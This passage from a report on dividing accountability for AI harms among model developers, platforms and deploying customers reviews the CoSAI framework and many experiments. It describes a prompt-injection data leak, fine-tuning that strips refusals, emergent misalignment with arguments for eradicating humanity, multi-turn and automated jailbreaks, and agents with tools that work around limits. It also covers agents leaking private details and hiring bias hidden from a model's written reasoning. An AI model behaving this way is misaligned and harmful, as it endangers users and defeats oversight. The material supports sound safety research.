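Three layers have two accountable parties each, which is compatible with the principle because a layer contains several components. The layers cover eight roles: model providers, data providers, companies that serve a model's outputs, platform providers, makers of agent frameworks, application developers, users and those who govern the system. One company may hold several roles. The health company, for instance, is both an application developer and the organisation that governs the service.

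For each component, the tables distinguish the party that is "responsible", which does the work, from the party that is "accountable", which in standard business usage means that it answers for the result. Oddly, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for fine-tuning but the model provider accountable for it. If an employer fine-tunes a model on its own prejudiced hiring decisions, the model provider would answer for the result, although it may never have seen those decisions. The assignment has some basis, because the provider can control the fine-tuning service it offers. When a customer runs the model on rented machines, nearly all these duties pass to the customer.

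### The coalition's example of a data leak

CoSAI works through a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. The attacker gets past the chatbot's safeguards and obtains personal data. The framework divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits how far the damage can spread.
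- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of them the chatbot may use, and having a plan for incidents.

Suppose an investigation finds that the chatbot could read every customer's record when it needed only the current customer's order. The application developer must repair the access controls, and if the deploying organisation had approved access to every record, it must change that decision. The model provider is still responsible for its part even if it calls the leak a configuration error, though it cannot promise a complete repair because prompt injection exploits how language models work.

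The example suits the framework because each party controls a different defence, which an investigator can check separately. Under CoSAI's framework, the parties would determine which layer's controls failed and who must repair them. The framework leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts, so "accountable" here does not mean legally liable.

### A harm that no single component causes

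The principle is harder to apply when every component works. Suppose a mother writes to the symptom checker, "My daughter is six weeks old and has a fever of 38.5." A privacy filter removes the age before the message reaches the model, because the health company wants to send as few personal details as possible. The search program then finds the passage that best matches the remaining words, which gives sound guidance on fever in adults and older children. The model follows that passage and recommends rest and fluids, but a six-week-old with such a fever needs urgent medical attention.

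Each component may have passed its own tests. The filter removed a personal detail, the search program found a matching passage, the passage was correct for most patients, and the model did not invent anything. Removing any one of these steps might have prevented the harm. The parties cannot determine which control failed if they judge each one only by its own specification.

CoSAI could reply that application design is a component, and that the application developer is accountable for it. The health company assembled the service, so it should have tested the parts together. This is a good answer, but it changes the principle, because one party now answers for the whole service, including every interaction between parts that nobody else has accepted responsibility for, while the others answer only for defined parts.

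Assigning an owner to each interaction would be impractical because four components can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. Someone has to be accountable for the whole service, and usually only the company that assembles it can test it as a whole.

The health company may still lack important information. Suppose the model always asked for the patient's age when it was missing, but stopped doing so after an update. The developer did not know that the health company depended on this question, and the company may not have known either. Under the Berkeley rule, the developer would probably have to test for and report changes in behaviour, and the health company would probably have to repeat its own tests after each update. Having a single accountable party makes it clearer who must organise the repair, but two parties with overlapping duties are more likely to catch the problem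 beforehand.

CoSAI departs from its own principle for highly autonomous agents. It grades agents from level 0, where they only provide information, to level 5, where they make decisions across several fields and people review those decisions afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the organisation using the agent is accountable for the agent's behaviour. At levels 2 and 3, accountability moves to the application developer, who must build in approval steps or limits. At levels 4 and 5, the agent provider and the application developer share accountability. The coding agent could move between these levels if the software company merely stopped requiring approval for each command. Sharing accountability at the highest levels is reasonable because an agent's actions come from its planning software, model and tools, but it brings back the ambiguity that the principle was supposed to remove.

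### Cybersecurity, privacy and AI frameworks compared

The frameworks differ less in whether they consider context than in what they assess and how they divide the work.

| | Cybersecurity | Privacy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thing protected** | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems | People's interests in how organisations handle data about them | People, organisations, society and the environment |
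| **Who is harmed** | The organisation running the system, and people who depend on it | First the people whose data it handles, then the organisation | Users, people who never use the system, groups and society |
| **Role of context** | Changes the rating of a system or known flaw | Forms part of the risk itself | Comes before measurement, and can change the system's behaviour as well as the consequences |
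| **Unit assessed** | A system or a software flaw | A data action, a flow of information or a planned use | A system in its setting, and also a model before it has one |
| **Division of duties** | The organisation running the system comes first, with contracts and cloud tables for suppliers | In European law the controller comes first and the processor follows instructions; NIST leaves the division to the parties | NIST: shared. Berkeley: by information and capability. Coalition for Secure AI: one party per component |
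| **Evidence required** | Severity scores, security tests, logs and audits | Risk worksheets, impact assessments and evidence that processing is lawful | Model documentation, tests in realistic conditions, monitoring records and tests of human override |

The AI column has two units of assessment, one for upstream safety and one for downstream, and a customer needs evidence about both. CoSAI recommends that customers obtain model documentation, bias evaluations and red-team results from the model provider. A clinic choosing a symptom checker would still have to find out how it answers the clinic's own patients.

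In 2023 NIST left evaluations of its framework's effectiveness to future work. CoSAI suggests measuring early success by whether an organisation has mapped all its AI systems to the five layers. An organisation could complete this mapping without making any of its systems safer.

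## Controlled experiments on the same model under different settings

Under AI frameworks, customers should describe the context of use before measuring risk. This makes sense only if the context changes what a system does. Researchers can test whether it does by taking one model, changing one thing a customer controls, such as the model's instructions or the documents it reads, and comparing the outputs.

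In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) explain why testing the bare model is not enough. They imagine two clinical services that use the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The services behave differently, but no test of the weights alone could show this because both use the same weights.

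If only the setting changes, a difference in outputs that is too large to be chance must come from that change. This is strong evidence about cause, but it covers only part of the formula for expected harm. The experimenter chooses the setting, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice. Most of these experiments also count outputs that another model has labelled harmful, and because nobody acts on those outputs, there is no actual harm to measure.

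### Adding documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, found that most models became less safe when they were given retrieved documents instead of relying on memory alone. It tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked highest. Eight of the eleven behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly for the worse. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

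For 94.7 per cent of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, so the paragraphs were rarely the source of the unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Only harmless documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
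| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

The last column is weaker evidence than the others because most of the unsafe documents were about malware. It therefore covers a different mix of questions, which the models might have answered more readily anyway. Gemma's low figures are also misleading. It refused 22.2 per cent of a set of harmless questions about Wikipedia articles, which suggests that it often could not use the documents at all.

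An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with harmless documents. In some, the model put a passage to a new use, for example by turning an account of police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added its own knowledge despite instructions to rely only on the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training has less effect here because summarising sources is unlike the exchanges developers use to train models to refuse.

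In that study the search program chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the content. It tested five small open-weight models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document that contained the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave the most harmful answers when the document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer had little effect on most of the models. Three of the five gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as without documents or at a lower rate, and Phi-4's rate rose slightly. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became much more harmful.

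All five models were safest with random documents, but many of them declined because the documents, about gardening for instance, did not contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish this from refusing to do harm, since the same model may comply once the search program finds a more relevant document.

The dangerous effect of documents that contain the answer therefore seems fairly general across models, while the effect of harmless documents depends on the model. A customer has good reason to check its documents and to repeat its safety tests with them in place. The second study is also limited, because it ran each test once and its three automated judges agreed with one another only moderately.

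The practical importance of the result depends on how often people ask harmful questions, which neither study measured. If one in a thousand questions to the symptom checker were harmful, then at Llama-3-8B's rates, 100,000 questions would produce 0.3 unsafe answers without documents and about 9 with them. If one in ten were harmful, the figures would be 30 and 920.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so experimenters can hold only the starting model fixed. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both since superseded, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that the developers' own usage policies prohibited. The share of responses with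 the highest possible harm score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened the models' refusals, although nothing in the dataset was meant to. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Customers who fine-tune to remove safeguards do far more damage. A handful of deliberately harmful examples removed most of the refusals in both models. But the Alpaca result matters more for dividing responsibility, because it shows that a well-meaning customer can undo some of the developer's safety training without noticing.

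Betley and colleagues later reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws led it to give harmful answers, including arguments for eradicating humanity, to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from weakened refusals because the people asking had not requested anything harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that any difference would come from the flaws and not from training on code. They also repeated the training with different random starting values. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that the original study chose its eight main questions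 afterwards because the answers were interesting. Those questions gave a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, against 6 per cent for 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

In the open-weight models that became misaligned, the problem appeared late in training, after the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task. A customer could therefore save copies during training, test each one and keep the last safe copy. This is impossible when the developer runs the fine-tuning and does not release intermediate copies, as with GPT-4o. For that model, Schreiber and Goldstein instead made smaller changes to the weights at each step, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. The developer therefore decides which precautions the customer can take, even though the customer chooses the data.

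Other follow-ups also make the effect look less sweeping. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), about 40 examples of good behaviour reversed it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. This is more reassuring for careful customers than the Alpaca result, but the two studies used different models, training settings and data. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset.

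They also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ considerably in which kinds they showed. An employer that fine-tunes a résumé screener and checks only its overall safety score could miss an increase in discrimination.

### Realistic detail in hiring prompts

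Customers can change a model's behaviour without training it, and even without meaning to. Earlier researchers had found that a sentence telling a model to ignore race and gender removed bias from simulated hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

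Karvonen and Marks took real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest candidates who were Black or White, male or female. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Without company details in the prompt, four open-weight models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly equal rates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between those rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached about 12 points, and with some single instructions they reached 15.

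Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. An employer that tested only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have missed it. Phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have explained the direction of the gap, but it remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted them.

The effects were also hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before deciding, but returned when the prompt asked them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning for any of these, so a recruiter who reviewed the explanations would have seen no sign of bias.

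Karvonen and Marks then tried a remedy that changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and for texts about men and women, and treated each difference as a direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along those directions. In the open-weight models, this cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1, in the same settings where the written instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The change lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

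Only the developer, or a customer that runs an open-weight model itself, can edit activations, because doing so requires access to the weights. For this harm, the customer's prompt brought out the bias, but editing the model's activations was the more reliable safeguard. The experiment was less realistic than actual hiring because most of the prompts had no detailed job description and no employer used the decisions.

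### Telling the right things to the right person

In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether it is proper to share a fact can depend on who receives it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) turns this idea into a test for agents that work across a person's applications. The test uses a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, a to-do list and other programs. Each of its 117 scenarios has a task, a recipient, and lists of what the agent's message must include and must leave out. The requests are ordinary, and there is no attacker.

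In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a contact named Nora a status update on what remained. The agent sent her all 12 entries, including four she should not have received, such as appointments with a vet and a plumber. Across 15 agents, the average rate of such leaks was 67.9 per cent. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios likely to make agents overshare, and they warn against treating this figure as an estimate of real-world risk.

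Goel and Gurevych added three different instructions to the system prompts of three agents. One required the agent, before writing anything, to name the recipient and list what would be appropriate for that person to know. This instruction cut leaks from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent of the tasks that the agents attempted. It also raised the share of messages that contained everything they needed from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. The other two instructions reduced leaks about as much.

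They compared this with an external filter, a separate model that removed items from the finished message. Across all tasks, the filter reduced leaks from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but it also reduced complete messages from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent. The filter had no information about the task, so it deleted things the recipient needed. The customer can take either measure, but the first worked much better because it put the safeguard where information about the task was available.

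These instructions worked when Goel and Gurevych tested them on three agents in one artificial workspace, whereas those in the hiring experiment failed. That may be only because nobody has yet added the kind of detail that made the hiring instructions fail.

### System prompts, tools and the software around a model

A system prompt can also reduce deliberate misuse. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a short safety instruction lowered an agent's scores on harmful tasks by an average of 37.3 per cent across several languages, and its scores on harmless tasks by 5.8 per cent. A ready-made filter on incoming prompts lowered scores on harmful tasks by 3.8 per cent in English, and by less in the other languages.

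How much protection a customer gets from such an instruction depends on how people use the service. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested a protective prompt on three models that operate applications on a screen. The prompt worked best against single requests. When the person built up to a harmful request over four turns, the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose by about 20 percentage points for every model. Two of the models also did worse over several turns without the prompt, so the prompt did not cause the increase. Still, a customer that tested only single requests would overestimate how much the prompt protects it.

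Unlike a safety instruction, access to tools can make a model behave less safely. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models that could only write text with the same models when they could also use tools, keeping the prompts and rules identical. Some models that had obeyed the rules in text broke them once they had tools, and some found multi-step ways around the limits. A developer that tests a model only in conversation may therefore learn little about how it will behave as a coding agent on a live server.

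In practice, a customer usually changes several elements at once by placing the model in a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and intermediate steps. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then in each of five harnesses built for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted a failure if any answer was harmful. The table shows the change in the failure rate, in percentage points, for requests made without any trick.

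| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Depending on the harness, GPT-5.2 either refused almost every request or complied with 72 per cent of them. The choice of harness had almost no effect on GPT-6-Luna in this test, but better models do not necessarily solve the problem. Lee and colleagues also ran an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's previous replies. It succeeded against GPT-6-Luna on 2 per cent of requests without a harness and on 8 to 30 per cent with one.

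Lee and colleagues cannot say which part of a harness causes the change, since each harness alters the instructions, context and tools together. This matters for assigning responsibility because different companies may have written those parts. A university laboratory that installs DrugAgent did not choose the model's training or most of the harness's instructions.

### Results that held across settings

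Some evidence suggests that the setting does not determine everything, so tests of the bare model have some value. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared settings using 60,112 scored answers, and published the main hypotheses before collecting the data. Six models took four safety tests, on social bias, truthfulness, flattery and the handling of safe and unsafe requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses.

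Two of the harnesses had little effect on average. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its draft. Each lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as practically equivalent.

The third harness split every question into parts, gave the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. But most of the tests were multiple-choice, and splitting the questions usually removed the answer options before the copies saw them. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself change the measured score by about 5 to 20 points. At least some of the 7.3-point drop may therefore be a measurement error rather than a change in the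 model's behavior.

Averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the test of flattery, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all four tests, the harness nearly closed a gap that might lead a customer to pay for Opus. Opus scored 85.2 per cent and Llama 4 scored 67.0 when both answered directly, but they scored about 70 and 68 in the harness. In a smaller test of whether a model helps users check its answers, Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly found that the same added instructions raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another.

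The ranking of models was more stable with retrieval. In the Bloomberg study, the models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Phi-4 was the safest of their five models in both conditions, although Qwen fell from third to last. In the privacy test, all 15 agents faced the same scenarios, and among those that completed most of their tasks, leak rates ranged from 14 to 98 per cent. That spread is larger than the effect of any instruction Goel and Gurevych tried.

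Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations partly predicted how well aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be afterwards. The customer's data causes the change, but the original model seems to influence which answers it affects.

A developer's choices therefore carry over into its customers' services, though not reliably enough for a customer to skip its own tests. A customer can reasonably use the bare model's score to rule out the worst candidates, but the score is a poor predictor of how the chosen model will behave with particular documents, instructions and tools.

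### Both safeguards at once

To separate the effect of a developer's safeguard from that of a customer's, researchers need results for four cases: neither safeguard, each one alone, and both together. None of these experiments covers all four, and published work that does is hard to find.

Karvonen and Marks come closest, combining an edit inside the model with written instructions of the kind an employer would use. But all their prompts contained an instruction against bias, so they did not measure the edit's effect without one. Those instructions may have added nothing once the edit was in place.

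Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it, a safeguard that a developer selling fine-tuning could apply to every customer's data. The rate of the most harmful responses fell from 31.8 per cent to about 20 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of refusals from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement. A developer can therefore repair part of the damage caused by a customer's fine-tuning, but the experiment did not include any safeguard on the customer's side.

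Lee and colleagues varied both the model and the harness, and their table shows that the harness's effect depended strongly on the model. DrugAgent added 70 points to one model's failure rate and nothing to another's. But those models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one thing the developer did.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They could take an open-weight model with and without its developer's safety training, run each version with and without a customer's system prompt, and give all four combinations the same requests. For the leading commercial models, they would need the developer's help, because customers cannot switch off safeguards trained into a model.

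## Human trials, field tests and usage records

In the experiments on unchanged models, nobody acted on the outputs, but people can add risks when they use a system. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or read correct advice to seek care and still stay at home. To measure these risks, researchers have to give a system to people or study the records of people who already use it.

### Medical scenarios, with and without people

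Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, ran the best-known trial of this kind. They gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which condition might be the cause and what care the person needed, from rest at home to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth had no AI and used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

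*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of the test scenarios. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the group without AI. The gap was smaller for the choice of care, where the models alone were right in 56.3 per cent of cases and the people using them in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

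*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models often named the right condition at some point in the conversation, but failed to ask for a missing detail or to make sure that the participant's final decision reflected the right answer.

A health company that relied on the first figure would expect its symptom checker to identify the condition for 949 patients in 1,000. The trial suggests that fewer than 345 of them would know their condition after using it. The way people describe their symptoms is part of the context in the formula for expected harm, and a test on tidy written cases makes that context unusually favourable. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, but this did not predict how real people would do, so simulated users are a poor substitute, at least for these models.

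The trial does not show who should close the gap. The developer could train the model to ask more questions, and the health company could make patients fill in a form before seeing any advice.

The study is also limited as evidence about real patients, because the participants were not ill and each had a written description of every relevant symptom. A real patient can feel the pain but may not know that last week's long flight matters, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, consider studies based on written cases insufficient. They would recruit people at home in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they used, which takes far longer than a session at a computer.

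The three models are also out of date. Newer ones may do better with people, but the weakness remains. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three current models four cases that each open with a vague, harmless-sounding complaint. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. With a short system prompt, no model did this, but they still did not reliably ask for the decisive fact. For example, only one of the three asked a vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

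### A system prompt tested on people with appointments

A trial by Google's researchers comes closer to measuring what a customer can change. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the same interface. The control group's system prompt contained instructions to stay on health topics, avoid giving medical advice and keep a running summary. With the other prompts, the model followed a fixed sequence in which it asked about the visit and the patient's history, explained what to expect, answered questions and drew up a list of points to raise.

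After the conversation, 73.8 per cent of respondents with the structured prompt felt prepared, against 57.0 per cent of the control group. Doctors who did not know the study's design rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2 per cent of completed sessions with the structured prompt, against 50.6 per cent in the control group. They rated medical safety about equally high in both groups. A few paragraphs of instructions therefore made the service more useful, but the trial provides no evidence that they prevented harm.

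The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings. A health company that watches only its satisfaction scores could therefore miss a decline in the quality of its advice.

Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a qualifying conversation, and the survey two weeks later covered only 95 conversations, so it is hard to say whom the results represent. People abandoned the preparation at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the comparison may still be fair, but those who finished were probably more motivated than most patients. The trial also excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders, for whom wrong advice can be especially dangerous. Google both developed and operated the service. A small clinic could copy the prompt but might not be able to test it on this scale.

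### Novices in a biology laboratory

The argument for restricting a model's biological abilities assumes that the model can help an untrained person succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the developers' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

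Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it, so the result is not strong evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the work proved much harder than they expected. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis designed after the results were in, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval for this estimate also includes no effect.

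The result surprised most of the specialists who had forecast it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As in the medical trial, the model scored highly on its own, but the people using it did not do correspondingly well.

There are two main explanations. One is that people acquire laboratory skill by practice and cannot get it from text. If so, better models will not help novices much. The other is that the 2025 models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND that supports the second explanation, at least in part. The models made frequent errors in the transcripts, including several consequential ones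 that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find a larger benefit. On biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were already 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to a 2026 study cited in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models but weak evidence about anyone using December 2026 models. It also leaves out trained biologists, who could make better use of the same advice, and people who would need to find their own materials and equipment.

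Slowness is a problem for any trial of this kind. Four new frontier models came out during this one, which METR reports took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether developers' quick pre-release tests still predict anything. It limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, such as a hosted model whose safeguards the developer can tighten after a bad result.

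### NIST's three levels of testing

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) instead compares several ways of testing the same application. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them at three levels:

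- In model testing, NIST put a fixed list of prompts to the application.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and stopped when they had what they needed.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. An application that had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot stood in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect allergies and preferences represented the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias, and a travel planner represented the risk that a model will confidently state something false. Withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules, so an application could not score well by refusing everything.

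Trained annotators then judged 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the judgments and questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10 for how far an application fell short of being valid and reliable. Higher scores mean more risk. NIST published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
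| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but each application's scores can be compared across levels of testing. Testing with fixed prompts showed the least risk for the travel planner and the television guide, but the most for the meal planner. One possible reason is that the meal planner's list had only eight prompts, several of them difficult, such as a barbecue for someone with coeliac disease, while field testers could ask for meals they wanted. A customer that had only the fixed-prompt results might have been too quick to approve the travel planner and to reject the meal planner.

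The television guide did worse with ordinary users than with people who were trying to break it. Attackers look for forbidden outputs, but an ordinary user may be disappointed by an answer that breaks no rule. In field testing, users gave the guide a risk score of 5.00, while annotators gave it 3.58. For the meal planner, users gave a lower score than annotators did, 2.03 compared with 3.56. The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps do not prove that either was wrong. Still, someone planning dinner may miss an unsuitable ingredient that an annotator would catch. In 111 of 964 judgements, the annotators could not determine whether the application had broken its rules.

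In its plan for ARIA, NIST hoped field testing would show how often an application does good or harm, and to whom. The pilot falls well short of that. Testers were told to imagine they wanted a meal or a trip, and they said afterwards how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. Each session was one short conversation. The scores have no margins of error, though NIST plans to work on them, and three examples are too few to show how the levels usually differ. The pilot's main contribution is a method that a customer could repeat with its own users and tasks.

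### What usage records show developers

Researchers create the settings for trials and field tests, so the results cannot show how common those settings are. Developers that run their models on their own machines have usage records that provide estimates of P(c), the probability of each context in the formula for expected harm.

OpenAI's largest published study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations, so no researcher had to read them, and found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 per cent of the total in a year. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. A developer with these figures cannot plausibly call medical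 use of its general-purpose chatbot unforeseeable.

Anthropic protects privacy in a similar way. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), its software grouped conversations by task, removed personal details and reported only groups above a minimum size. This works well for measuring which occupations use AI most but badly for detecting rare harms, because a dangerous use that occurs in a handful of conversations may never form a group large enough to be reported. Developers also use separate systems to search for abuse, but outsiders learn much less about those.

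Analyses of usage records can also leave out small populations. One comparison of countries in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) includes only those with at least 200 observations in the sample. Use per person was higher in richer countries, and Anthropic could only suggest reasons, such as better internet connections, different kinds of jobs and greater trust in AI. The excluded countries are probably among those where the least is known about how well the model serves people.

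Developers can learn more about their customers from records of business use. In September 2025, Anthropic found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface handed over whole tasks in 77 per cent of the transcripts, compared with about half on its consumer website. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic interpreted as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. A developer can therefore see how supervision changes as users gain experience, which a test before release could hardly show. For agents that customers built themselves, however,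 Anthropic analysed individual tool calls, because it could not reliably tell how each customer's software connected them.

These samples are very large, but they do not represent all AI use. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts and left out business customers, people who had opted out of sharing their data for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. Each company has data only on its own service. The records also become outdated quickly, since a new model or feature can change what people do within months.

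### What each party cannot see

A transcript usually ends before any harm occurs. When the symptom checker tells a woman to rest and she has a heart attack that night, the developer's record contains only the advice. In January 2026, Anthropic began using Claude to estimate from transcripts how often Claude succeeds at its tasks. This method can detect an answer that ignores the question, but not a repair that looked complete and failed the next morning.

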